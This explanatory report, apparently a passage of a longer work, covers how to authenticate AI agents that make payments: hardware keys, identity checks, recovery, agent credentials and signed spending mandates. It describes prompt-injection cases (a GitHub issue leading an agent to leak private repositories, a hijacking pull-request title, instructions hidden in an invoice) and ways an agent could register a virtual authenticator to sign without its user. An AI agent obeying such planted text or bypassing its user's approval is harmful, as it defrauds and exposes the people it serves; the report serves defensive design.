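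AAL3 bans exportable keys because the login is meant to prove that the finance manager has a particular device and can unlock it. If the key may exist in two places, using it no longer proves that she has the device. The login also becomes only as strong as the account that syncs the key, and that account may accept a password and a text message. If the key can't leave the device, a thief has to steal the device, and the manager will probably notice that it is missing.

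AAL3 also requires authenticators validated under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, so the newest products may not qualify. According to Yubico, its validated keys stay on firmware 5.7.4, and keys with firmware 5.8 don't count as FIPS keys. A company that has to meet AAL3 should therefore order validated keys with the older firmware and do without the new features.

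Even a login at AAL3 doesn't show who authorised a payment later in the day. The 15-minute inactivity limit doesn't help much if an agent works in the finance manager's session, because an agent that checks for new invoices every ten minutes would probably keep the session open until the 12-hour limit. For actions in the upper tiers, the bank should require a new signature each time, whatever the level of the login.

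### Whether a person touched the device

Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, points out that internet logins all assume a human at the keyboard. When an AI agent logs in instead, the usefulness of the user presence flag depends on what counts as a touch.

On a separate security key, the touch sensor connects to the key's own chip, so software on the laptop can request a signature but can't press the sensor. An authenticator that runs as a program on the agent's own machine may not have this protection. W3C says the claims of an authenticator built into the browser may be no more trustworthy than the browser's own data. If a password manager uses a "Continue" button for consent, an agent that controls the mouse may be able to click it, unless the operating system blocks simulated clicks.

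The W3C standard also specifies virtual authenticators, software devices that a program can add to a browser it controls, so that developers can test websites automatically without a person present. By default, a virtual authenticator reports that the user consents every time, and another setting makes every PIN or fingerprint check succeed. An agent that operates a browser through the same testing interface could add one. It wouldn't have the finance manager's private key, so it couldn't sign with her existing credential. But if the bank lets a logged-in user register new devices without attestation, the agent could register the virtual one from inside her session. It could then produce valid signatures in her absence, with flags indicating a touch and a PIN check.

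The user verification flag also has weaknesses. With many security keys, the user types the PIN on the computer's keyboard, where malware can record it. On a compromised laptop, the flag therefore shows only that someone or something supplied the right PIN. A fingerprint sensor on the key avoids this. W3C also notes that verification doesn't identify a particular person, because several people can know one PIN or enrol their fingerprints on one device. A company that wants to attribute an approval to one person has to forbid sharing, because the signature won't reveal it.

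If an agent runs on a remote server and requests reach the finance manager's authenticator over a network, someone far away can trigger the prompt, and W3C warns that users can be tricked into approving such requests. She could also approve the wrong request at her desk if she leaves her security key plugged into the computer the agent uses. The key may start blinking while she is logging in to something else, and a key without a screen can't show her which request she is about to sign. It is safer to keep the approver's authenticator on a machine the agent can't control.

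### Evidence from real attacks

The best-known figures on phishing come from Google and are now seven years old. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Security questions and similar checks stopped as few as 10% of the attempts based on phishing. Google's summary of the research compared methods that use a device:

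| Method | Automated bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The security key figures come from people who used only security keys. They had chosen extra protection and were probably more careful than average, so their caution may explain part of the difference. But there is also a technical reason for the result, and the gap is widest for targeted attacks, where a skilled attacker has time to fool even a careful person.

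A phishing campaign in 2022 gave a closer comparison. By its own account, the internet company Cloudflare learned on 20 July that at least 76 employees had received text messages within a minute, linking to a copy of its login page. The attackers had registered the domain less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to have caught it. Three employees entered their passwords. The fake page then asked for a one-time code, which the attackers could have entered on the real page at once, but Cloudflare had issued all its staff security keys instead of using codes, so the attackers couldn't log in. A similar attack around the same time succeeded against Twilio, a communications company. The security firm Group-IB later linked the campaign to nearly 10,000 stolen logins at more than 130 organisations.

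Cloudflare's report is persuasive because the three employees had already typed in their passwords when the security keys kept the attackers out. But the company is reporting on its own success, and it differed from the victims in other ways.

All of this evidence concerns outsiders trying to log in as someone else. It doesn't show that hardware keys stop a harmful payment by an agent that the finance manager has let into her own session.

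### Stolen sessions, weaker fallbacks and EUCLEAK

After a login, the bank's server usually gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request. A session cookie typically works as a bearer token, so malware that copies it can continue the session on another computer without using the security key. Short sessions limit how long a stolen cookie works. Requiring a new signature from the key for each important action is better, because a stolen cookie can't produce one.

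Attackers can also try to avoid the security key. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity firm flags FIDO authentication downgrade phishing attack risk* describes an attack that the security firm Proofpoint demonstrated in August 2025. Ordinary phishing kits fail with an error when an account uses a FIDO credential such as a passkey. Proofpoint's researchers modified a kit to push the victim to a weaker method, such as a code from an authenticator app. The kit then captured the code and the session cookie, and the attacker loaded the cookie into another browser.

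Proofpoint had seen no criminals using the method, and it sells protection against phishing, so its claim of a significant emerging threat should be treated with some caution. Biometric Update adds that another recent report of a downgrade attack on passkeys was later walked back. But the weakness is real, because many accounts with a passkey still accept a weaker sign-in method, which an attacker can target without breaking the passkey's cryptography. For approvers, the bank should switch off every weaker method and register a second security key as a spare.

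EUCLEAK, by contrast, is a flaw in the hardware. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab showed how to extract private keys from YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than 5.7. The fault was in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon, where one step of the signing calculation took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret values. Roche could work out the private key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions during signing. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security certifications.

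To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to get hold of the device, open its casing and take measurements for a few minutes with equipment costing about $11,000. The attacker usually also needs the victim's password or PIN. The computation can be done later, after the device has been returned. Phishing remains a much greater danger for most people, but the attack might be worth the expense if the victim's key can release millions of pounds and the device is left in a hotel room for an hour. Owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so the remedy is to replace the device.

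The signature counter can help detect a copied key. Suppose the finance manager's counter stands at 40 when the attacker copies her key. The attacker signs in with the copy and reports 41, which the bank accepts and stores. When she next signs in, her own key also reports 41. Because the number hasn't risen, the bank knows that a copy may exist, although W3C points out that a faulty device can cause the same mismatch. The warning comes only after the attacker has signed something, and it never comes for devices that always report zero.

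## Establishing who holds the credential: identity checks, enrolment and recovery

A signature made on Friday can prove that it came from the security key the bank registered in March, but not that the key belongs to the finance manager. That link comes from enrolment, when someone checks who she is and adds her public key to her account.

NIST grades identity checks separately from logins. Its authenticator levels measure how well a login proves control of a key. Its identity assurance levels, IAL1 to IAL3, measure how well the provider has established whose key it is. A company that uses the best hardware but checks identity carelessly can tell that the same person is logging in each time, but not who that person is.

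### NIST's three identity levels

In an identity check, the provider collects evidence such as a passport, confirms that it is genuine, and then confirms that it belongs to the person presenting it. NIST grades the evidence as fair, strong or superior. An employee card is fair evidence and a driving licence is usually strong. Superior evidence, such as an electronic passport, contains digitally signed data that the provider can check cryptographically. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets these rules:

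| Requirement | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | One piece, of any grade | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL2 |
| Setting | Online or in person, with or without staff | Same as IAL1 | In person with trained staff, or at the provider's own kiosk with staff on video |
| Link between person and evidence | A returned code, a login to a related account, or a face match | Similar methods with stricter rules, for example a code sent by post for strong evidence | A face match or another biometric match |
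| Biometric kept on file | Not required | Not required | Required |
| First authenticator | Registered online, sent to a confirmed address or issued in person | Same as IAL1 | Issued or registered in person |

IAL2 and IAL3 require the same documents. IAL3 is stronger because the person has to appear, and because the provider keeps a biometric sample that it can use in a later recovery or dispute. (NIST's text on IAL3 requires a match with the strongest document, while its summary table says all of them. Checking them all satisfies both.)

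At IAL2, a provider can skip the face match by posting a code to the person's address. NIST warns that relatives and close associates can intercept these codes. That risk may be acceptable for a benefits account, but a company with five approvers can meet each of them in person, so it should use IAL3, at least for anyone who approves top-tier actions.

No level of identity check establishes that a person has authority to approve an action. A finance manager's passport is good evidence of her name, but it doesn't show that she may approve a £5,000 payment.

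### Forged faces and injected video

A remote check relies on a camera, which an attacker can exploit in two ways. As NHIMG's *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance* explains, a presentation attack puts a fake, such as a photo or a mask, in front of a real camera. An injection attack tampers with the camera, the data stream or the device so that the provider receives forged video. A test that looks for the edge of a mask may miss an injected deepfake, which may have no such edge.

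Digital Government Hub's *NIST Digital Identity Guidelines* lists controls against injection attacks and forged media among the additions in the 2025 revision. For example, if staff compare a face with a document after the images are captured, NIST requires tests that a live person and a physical document were present at capture. At IAL3, the provider rather than the applicant supplies the sensors, and staff check for materials such as putty or glue where they take the biometric.

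The engineering firm Arup lost about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to a deepfake video call in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message supposedly from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts.

The Arup employee accepted familiar faces on a video call as proof of who was giving the instruction. The callers didn't need to steal the employee's credentials, so a stricter identity check on the employee wouldn't have helped. If Arup's rules had required the chief financial officer to sign such an instruction with his key, the callers would have needed that key as well as his likeness. A company that replaces lost security keys after a video call is open to the same trick.

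### Enrolling an approver

Hiring checks can fail to establish who an employee is. In July 2024, the security training firm KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check, using a stolen US identity and a photo altered with AI. The background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 noticed something was wrong when the new employee's laptop began loading malware, and said it lost no data.

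US prosecutors described a much larger scheme in the case of Christina Chapman, who kept company laptops at her home in Arizona so that North Korean workers would appear to be in the United States. The scheme involved 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. A security key sent to that address would probably have offered little protection, because she could have plugged it in and touched it whenever a worker asked.

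For the finance manager, the company could use the following procedure:

1. Two members of staff who don't report to her meet her in person. They check the digital signature on her passport's chip, compare her face with the portrait and compare her details with her staff record.
2. In the same session, she registers two security keys from the company's stock on a computer that no agent can control. She chooses a PIN for each key and tells nobody.
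3. The system checks both keys' attestation. The staff record the models, serial numbers and public keys, with the time and the names of everyone present.
4. Someone who wasn't in the session, such as the finance director, assigns her authority: which actions she may approve, up to what amount and until when.
5. The company notifies her, her manager and the other approvers. For the first seven days, she can approve only small payments.

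The identity check and the registration should happen together, because otherwise one person could pass the check and another could collect the keys. If an IAL3 provider separates them, NIST requires it to compare a fresh biometric sample with the one from the identity check. NIST also recommends registering at least two authenticators so that people need recovery less often.

If one administrator enrols approvers and another assigns their authority, neither can create an approver alone. A new approver can sign for many later actions, so enrolling one belongs in the tier that requires several people. The company's AI agents should have no permission to register authenticators or assign authority, even if they handle other help-desk work.

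The seven-day wait is a suggestion, and NIST sets no such period. The wait gives the real finance manager time to object if someone else has enrolled in her name. It should apply to every new key, including a second key for an established approver, because attackers often target people who already have authority.

### Attackers who enrol their own passkeys

A 2026 Security Boulevard article was headlined "Attackers Can't Steal Passkeys, So They're Enrolling Their Own". The identity company Okta documented one such campaign in July. According to *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026), callers tell employees they need to register a new passkey for their Microsoft account and direct them to a fake page with the employer's logo.

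The employee enters a password on the fake page, and the attacker probably types it into the real Microsoft page within seconds. The attacker sees which further check Microsoft requires and makes the fake page ask for the same one. Once inside, the attacker can register their own passkey. Meanwhile, the fake page keeps the employee busy by asking them to save a meaningless "recovery key" made of random words and then confirm the last word.

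Microsoft emails the account's owner whenever someone adds a passkey. Here the genuine email makes the fraud more convincing, because the employee has just been trying to add one. Alerting only the approver is therefore a weak safeguard. The company should also alert someone who can check the new passkey against a list of enrolment appointments.

Okta inferred much of this from the attackers' code and did not directly observe them taking over any Microsoft accounts, so the campaign's success rate is unknown. Victims may also struggle to repair the damage. Corbado, a company that sells passkey software, cites an August 2026 Cornell study in which almost none of the 31 participants found or removed an attacker's passkey.

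A passkey that an attacker enrols resists phishing as well as the owner's does, and the server detects nothing unusual when the attacker uses it. Enterprise attestation would block its enrolment, because the company didn't buy the attacker's key.

### Recovery after loss, departure or a change of role

An attacker who can't defeat a security key may try to get someone to replace it. In August 2023, attackers phoned the help desk that the outsourcing company Cognizant ran for the cleaning-products maker Clorox. According to Clorox's 2025 lawsuit, help-desk staff reset passwords and multi-factor authentication without checking who was calling. Clorox puts its damages at about $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility and says Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services. In September 2023, attackers broke into the casino company MGM Resorts, reportedly after a similar call,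 and MGM estimated that the attack reduced its earnings by about $100 million. Both sums also reflect what happened after the attackers got in, so they don't measure the cost of a bad reset alone.

Recovery has to be as strong as enrolment because both produce a new key that the bank accepts as the finance manager's. If enrolment requires a passport and a meeting but a reset requires only a date of birth and a convincing voice, an attacker will ask for a reset. A quorum doesn't solve this if one help desk can reset both directors' keys.

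Synced passkeys also depend on the cloud account that syncs them, and the company does not control how that account is recovered. *How attackers bypass synced passkeys* (The Hacker News, 2025) points out that the account may be an employee's personal Apple account, if the employee has signed in to it on a work computer.

If the finance manager loses one security key, she should report it at once so that the company can block it. She can keep working with her spare and register a replacement in another supervised session. If she loses both, she must repeat the whole enrolment, including the meeting and the waiting period. Staff should check her against the biometric or portrait on file, because a thief who has both keys may also have her passport.

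This is slow, but the company should rarely need it. Suppose each of its ten keys has a 5% chance of loss in a year, and the company replaces a lost key within a week. It would lose one key every two years on average. The chance of losing the same person's other key during that week is about 0.1%, so if losses were independent, someone would lose both about once in 2,000 years. In practice, the most likely cause is the theft of a bag containing both keys, so the spare should stay in a safe at the office. For urgent work, the company can rely on another approver who already has authority, which is much safer than a quick reset.

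When an approver leaves, the company should first remove her authority to approve actions, then remove her access to email and other systems, and then block and collect her keys. It should keep her public keys and enrolment record, because an auditor may need to check her old signatures. An approver who changes role can keep the same keys, but the company should remove her old authority before granting any new authority. Otherwise, someone who moves from finance to purchasing might be able to order goods and approve the payment for them.

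### OpenAI's rule for security researchers

OpenAI combines identity checks with hardware keys in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it also calls Daybreak. The programme gives vetted security researchers access to models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. In *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (April 2026), OpenAI said that individual members using its most capable cyber models would need a stricter account setting from 1 June. The setting switches off passwords and recovery by email or text message, but at that stage users could still choose a passkey stored in software.

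By 20 August, OpenAI required individual members to register a physical security key by 1 September, according to its help page. Yubico (2026) announced on 1 September that the requirement had taken effect. A later version of the help page gives existing individual members until 1 October, so OpenAI apparently extended their deadline by a month. In April, OpenAI said that organisations could instead attest that their own sign-on system resists phishing.

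The hardware key must have FIDO2 certification and a private key that can't leave the device, and OpenAI checks its attestation when the member registers it. A passkey on a phone doesn't qualify. Members must also pass an identity check, which includes government ID and runs through the verification company Persona, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. These steps show that someone passed an identity check for the account and that a genuine hardware key is registered to that account.

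Identity checks don't show that the person who passed is the one using the account today. The FIDO Alliance argues that OpenAI's hardware-key rule makes compromised accounts harder to create and resell. That is probably true of bulk sales, but a member can still give someone else a security key and its PIN. Members may not even need the hardware key for every login, because OpenAI lets them keep other passkeys for signing in. Programs that use the models through OpenAI's developer interface send an API key, a secret that works for anyone who copies it. A login also doesn't show whether the member is defending a network or attacking one.

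OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its identity verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked some members to verify again. The company didn't explain the fault, but a hardware key could not have made up for it.

Under the rule, a member whose account no longer has a qualifying key can lose access, and has to repeat the identity check after fixing the problem. A company could usefully copy this part of the rule by suspending an approver's authority whenever her account falls below two registered keys, and restoring it only after a supervised session.

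Recovery is harder for OpenAI because it can't easily meet its users. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes single-use recovery keys, which start a 48-hour wait before the user can regain the account. Support staff can't skip the wait or add a new sign-in method, which removes the kind of help-desk reset Clorox describes. But anyone who copies a recovery key can use it, so the protection depends on the owner noticing within 48 hours. Someone who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently. A company that can meet its approvers in person doesn't need to give them a recovery secret.

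## Giving the agent its own key and limited authority

Careful enrolment ties a key to the finance manager, but if the agent works through her login, the bank receives both their requests under her name and the auditor can't tell them apart. If the agent has its own key pair, the bank can distinguish its requests from hers, and the company can block the agent without locking her out. The company can also give the agent less authority than she has. She is allowed to pay up to £10,000, which is far more than an agent needs for routine bills.

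### What goes wrong when agents borrow credentials

Developers store code on GitHub in repositories, some public and some private. Many connect an agent to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models with tools. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on this setup. The attacker hides instructions in an issue, normally a bug report, and posts it in a user's public repository. When the user's agent reads the issue, it follows the instructions, fetches data from the user's private repositories and publishes it in a public pull request.

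This attack was a demonstration, not a known theft, and it exploited no bug in GitHub's MCP server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because it worked through the user's account. The researchers told DevClass that developers can avoid the leak by checking each action, but they suspected that many users choose "always allow". An agent whose own credential covered only the public repository would have had no private data to leak.

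In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The code searched each developer's machine for passwords, keys and tokens, and ran any AI command-line tools it found there to help with the search. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 stolen credentials from 1,079 machines, according to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposed design for agent credentials. The attackers could take them because any program running under the developer's account could read the files that held them.

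Such secrets are still the usual way to connect an agent. Ganesan cites an analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on API keys or personal tokens that stay the same until someone changes them. Only 8.5% use OAuth. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117, or about 9%, still worked. These figures measure exposure rather than misuse, but anyone who finds a working key in a public file can use it.

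Borrowed credentials also cause trouble when people leave. If an agent pays bills through the finance manager's account, it stops paying them when she resigns and the company closes the account. To avoid this, someone may keep the account open, so that payments continue in the name of a person who no longer works there.

### A short-lived credential for a running program

Engineers call a running program a workload, and they already have methods for giving each one an identity. A working group called WIMSE at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is writing common rules. Campbell, Salowey and colleagues (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Credentials*, define a token that ties a workload's name to a public key. For the invoice agent, the process might run like this:

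1. The software around the agent generates a key pair when it starts.
2. An identity server checks the environment, for example which machine the agent is on and whether its software matches the approved version.
3. If the checks succeed, the server signs a token with the agent's name, its public key and an expiry time.
4. With each request, the agent's software sends the token and a fresh proof signed with the private key. The proof names the intended recipient and lasts for minutes.
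5. Before the token expires, the server repeats its checks and issues a new one.

The example token in the draft lasts one hour. As with DPoP, a thief who copies only the token can't use it. A thief who also copies the private key can impersonate the agent until the token expires, which is half an hour on average if the theft happens at a random moment. A stolen ordinary API key can be used until someone notices the theft.

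*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to AI agents in a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). AIMS requires every agent to have a unique name and a credential that expires. The language model itself must not have access to any credentials, because an attacker could prompt it to reveal them. When an agent acts for someone, its access token names the agent in one field and the person in another. The bank can therefore tell that the invoice agent is acting for the finance manager, which it could not do if the agent used the manager's login.

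The AIMS draft leaves hardware optional. It says that secure chips can improve assurance but that systems can work together without them, and it doesn't prescribe any particular check on the environment. A proposal for grading workload identities, published through the IETF (2025), notes that secure chips and enclaves aren't feasible everywhere that programs run, so leaving hardware optional makes sense for a general standard. But a company choosing a server for an agent that makes payments can insist on a secure chip.

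The bank can't tell from the token whether an agent keeps its key in a chip or in a text file, because the tokens may look identical. Campbell and colleagues tell verifiers not to infer hardware protection from the token alone, so the bank needs separate attestation. In June 2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* still listed the proposals for adding attestation to these tokens as individual drafts, not the group's own documents.

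All these rules may change. The AIMS text described here dates from July 2026. By September the WIMSE group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own document. According to Ganesan, the new document doesn't tie an agent's key to a device or a person's passkey either.

Short expiry times matter because switching an agent off doesn't cancel the tokens it already has. Campbell and colleagues don't define a way to revoke a token, although a company can keep its own list of blocked tokens. They also warn that several copies of a program may share one name. If the company runs six copies of the invoice agent, the auditor can't tell which one made a payment unless each has its own name or the log includes the token's optional serial number.

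### A mandate for the paying agent

A workload token identifies the agent but doesn't define what it may do. Kasselman and colleagues expect someone to turn a plain-language task into specific permissions, but their draft doesn't cover the method or the policy format. For the example company, "pay June's invoices" might become the following mandate, which the finance manager signs.

| Term | Content |
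| --- | --- |
| Agent | The hash of the invoice agent's public key |
| Key protection | A dedicated secure chip, or better |
| Services | The bank's payment service, the invoice archive and the supplier file |
| Actions | Read invoices, read supplier records, pay suppliers on file |
| Limit for one payment | £250 without fresh approval |
| Cumulative limits | £1,000 a day and £5,000 in total without fresh approval |
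| Valid | 1 June, 09:00, to 30 June, 18:00 |
| Fresh approval needed | Payments from £250.01 to £10,000; the first payment to any supplier; the first payment after a supplier's bank details change; anything that would exceed a cumulative limit |
| Delegation | To sub-agents, which may not delegate further |

The agent may do only what the mandate allows. It can't send email, edit the supplier file or change its own mandate. The mandate identifies the agent by its key rather than its name, so another program that calls itself "invoice agent" gets none of its authority.

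As in payment law, the cumulative limits stop the agent from splitting a large sum into many small payments. A £250 payment every minute would total £120,000 in an eight-hour day, but the daily limit stops the agent after four payments.

A signature can't enforce a cumulative limit, because each payment can look acceptable on its own. Something outside the agent has to keep the running total. If the company uses two banks, each sees only part of the spending, so the company needs its own checkpoint in front of both. The checkpoint also has to reserve each payment's amount against the limit before releasing it. Suppose the agent has £200 left for the day and submits two £150 payments at the same moment. If the checkpoint compares both with the old total before recording either, both go through.

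Because the mandate expires each month, someone has to look at the terms again to renew it. People pay less attention to a screen they have seen many times, so the renewal screen should highlight what has changed since the last mandate.

### How a sub-agent's mandate narrows

Suppose the invoice agent passes the monthly subscriptions to a sub-agent. The sub-agent gets its own key and a child mandate, whose terms must each be at least as strict as those in the parent mandate.

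| Term | Invoice agent | Subscriptions sub-agent | A change the checkpoint would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Services | Bank, invoice archive, supplier file | Bank, supplier file | Adding email |
| One payment | £250 | £40 | £300 |
| Total | £5,000 | £200 | £6,000 |
| Expiry | 30 June | 7 June | 1 July |
| Fresh approval | As in the mandate above | The same, and for any price rise | Dropping approval for first payments |
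| Key protection | Secure chip | Secure chip | Key in a file |

Ganesan sets this rule for services, actions, expiry and key protection, and requires attestation for every agent's key in the chain. The rows on money and fresh approval apply the same idea. The list of permitted actions may only shrink, and the list of actions that need a person's approval may only grow.

Comparing each child with its parent isn't enough for cumulative limits, however. If the invoice agent creates ten sub-agents with a total of £1,000 each, every child mandate is narrower than the parent's £5,000, but together they allow £10,000. The checkpoint has to apply a further condition:

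*s* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *L*

Here *s* is what the parent agent has spent itself, each *c* is the total allowed to one sub-agent, and *L* is the parent's limit. If the invoice agent has spent £1,800, it can give three sub-agents £1,000 each, bringing the total to £4,800, but it can't give £1,000 to a fourth. It must then count the £3,000 as spent to stay within its own limit.

Alternatively, the checkpoint can charge every payment to the parent's running total and let the sub-agents share what remains. That wastes less of the budget, but one faulty sub-agent can use it all up.

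### The Agent Authenticator design

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, combines an agent key, attestation and a signed mandate. Nobody has yet built a full version, and the security analysis is informal, with no proofs or measurements. For now, it is useful as a detailed account of what each component should do.

The authenticator is a separate program on the agent's machine that runs outside the agent's user account or sandbox. It creates the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service, and the model never receives them. It also checks the mandate before signing. Ganesan puts this check outside the agent because of a series of attacks in 2025 and 2026 on coding agents, in which content in a repository could switch off safeguards that ran inside the agent.

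The runtime, the software that launches the agent and controls its network connections, does the job that the browser does for a passkey. It reads the site's address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model can request a payment but can't choose which site the signature is for. An agent lured to a fake bank site therefore gets no signature there, although malware that takes over the runtime could supply a false address.

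The finance manager signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The authenticator shows her the terms in plain language on her computer or phone. It then hashes the mandate and uses the hash as the WebAuthn challenge, in place of the random value used in a normal login. Her security key signs the challenge as usual, so she needs no new hardware, and her signature is valid only for the exact terms she signed.

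When the agent makes a request, the authenticator signs the site's address, the site's challenge, the hash of the mandate, the action and a counter. It also signs two flags, one indicating that the action is within the mandate and the other that a person approved this specific action. If the second flag is set, the request must also include that person's signature.

The bank should treat the counter with some caution. Under the design, the bank revokes the credential if the counter fails to rise, because that suggests a copied key. An agent that sends requests in parallel could trigger a revocation by accident if request 42 arrives before request 41.

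The signed data also includes an assurance level, one of four grades that summarise many manufacturers' attestation formats. The highest grade uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that isolates code and keys from the rest of the machine.

| Level | Where the key is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 | In software | A key file on a laptop |
| AL1 | In a system key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity | An ordinary cloud server |
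| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, on a machine whose other software isn't isolated | A TPM in a PC, or the Secure Enclave in a Mac |
| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent's code and reports a hash of the runtime | A cloud server with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP |

A bank could then require AL2 for payments without studying each chip. The levels describe how well the key and code are protected, but they don't measure the model's judgement, so an agent at AL3 is just as likely as one at AL0 to follow instructions hidden in an invoice.

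Ganesan expects the design to contain the GitHub leak and block the Nx theft, and describes these as qualitative judgements. Containing the GitHub leak depends on the mandate. If a user lists the private repositories alongside the public one for convenience, the agent can still leak them.

The second is also less certain than "block" suggests. Hardware keys would leave the malware fewer secrets to copy, but some older services accept only ordinary tokens, which the authenticator would have to obtain and protect. The Nx malware also ran the victims' AI tools. The authenticator won't sign for programs it didn't launch, but malware might start the genuine agent in the normal way and give it a malicious task. Ganesan concedes that most desktop operating systems can't attest which program requested a signature, and that an attacker with administrator rights defeats the check.

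### Purchases with no human present

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Google helped develop, apply signed mandates to shopping. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as a way to express what a user has allowed and Verifiable Intent as a way to prove it to others.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the user wants to buy, and a payment mandate covers how she wants to pay. Each can be open, with conditions but no final purchase, or closed, with an exact amount for a finished shopping basket.

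Suppose the finance manager wants ten monitors but thinks the price will fall. Before going on holiday, she signs an open checkout mandate for ten monitors at no more than £150 each from an approved shop. She also signs an open payment mandate for up to £1,500 on the company card by Friday. At 3 a.m. on Wednesday, the price drops to £142 each. The agent fills the basket and closes both mandates at £1,420.

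If she had been present, she could have authorised the final basket herself, but in her absence the agent authorises it within her conditions. The auditor can then prove that she allowed a purchase of this kind and that £1,420 was within her limit. But she didn't strictly approve this particular purchase, because she never saw it. The company can't show that she wanted this model of monitor, or that she would still have wanted ten on Wednesday.

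The evidence is therefore only as good as the conditions the user sets. Software can check a price, quantity, shop or date, but it can't reliably check that the monitors are "good for design work". The agent has to use its own judgement for any condition that vague.

Verifiable Intent links the user to a key, often one on her own device, and records her conditions in a form that shops, card networks and banks can each check. The holder can show each party only the part it needs, so the shop might see the items and the bank the amount. One common way to do this is to sign a separate hash for each field, which lets the holder reveal one field and hide the others without invalidating the signature. Verifiable Intent works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it.

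Both schemes focus on proving what the user allowed. The Agent Authenticator adds evidence about where the agent's key is. Ganesan knows of no product that ties an agent's key to both attested hardware and a passkey-signed mandate in a single credential.

Google and Mastercard have contributed their schemes to the FIDO Alliance, whose Payments Technical Working Group is developing standards for payments by agents. Kaushik argues that without a common standard, companies will build incompatible systems. The FIDO Alliance has an interest in making this argument, but the risk is real. For example, if one bank reads "up to £1,500" as a limit per purchase and another reads it as a total, the same signature authorises different amounts.

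The FIDO Alliance has also formed a working group on how agents authenticate. NIST's project on agent identity was still at the consultation stage in June 2026. A company that sets up an agent to make payments now will probably have to write its own mandate format and replace it later.

### Hijacked agents and forged attestation

A mandate limits what a hijacked agent can do but doesn't prevent hijacking. Suppose a dishonest supplier is already on file and hides instructions in an invoice. Under the June mandate, those instructions could make the agent pay that supplier £250 four times a day for five days, reaching the £5,000 total. Every payment would have a valid token, a signature from genuine hardware and a mandate that allowed it. The company should therefore set each cumulative limit at the amount it can afford to lose before someone checks the payments.

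Spending limits don't stop the invoice agent from leaking data. It can read every supplier's bank details and may be able to send some of them out through a service it has permission to use. Ganesan describes a 2026 attack, known as Comment and Control, in which a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents. They leaked secrets through the code-hosting service, so blocking every other site wouldn't have helped. The reference field of a bank payment can also carry a few characters of data to the recipient. It is safer to let the agent see only the invoices that are due and have the bank's software fill in the account numbers, so that the agent never reads them.

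Attestations can also be false. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the TEEs in recent Intel and AMD server processors. They placed a probe between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys, including the key that an Intel machine uses to sign attestations.

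An attacker with such a key can forge a statement that an agent is running inside a TEE when it is running on an ordinary computer. To extract the key, the attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats their TEEs protect against, and Ganesan's analysis excludes them too.

The attack requires physical access, but not to the company's own server. A key taken from any genuine machine, including one the attacker bought, may satisfy a bank that accepts every valid Intel attestation. The bank should accept AL3 claims only from machines it can match to a known data centre, much as a company can accept only the security keys it bought. This check doesn't protect against the data centre's own staff, who can touch the servers, although TEEs are often sold as protection against them. Moving a paying agent from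 AL2 to AL3 isn't a good enough reason to raise the £250 limit.

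## Binding an approval to one exact action

The June mandate requires the invoice agent to get the finance manager's fresh approval for any payment above £250. When the agent tries to pay a supplier £5,000, the bank therefore has to know whether she approved that payment.

A bank could ask a customer to log in again before her AI agent makes a payment. OAuth's step-up authentication standard lets a service demand a stronger or more recent login. Suppose she touches her security key at 15:11. Her signature covers the bank's address and a random challenge, but nothing about a payment. If the agent pays £5,000 at 15:12 and £9,000 at 15:13, her login doesn't show which payment, if either, she approved.

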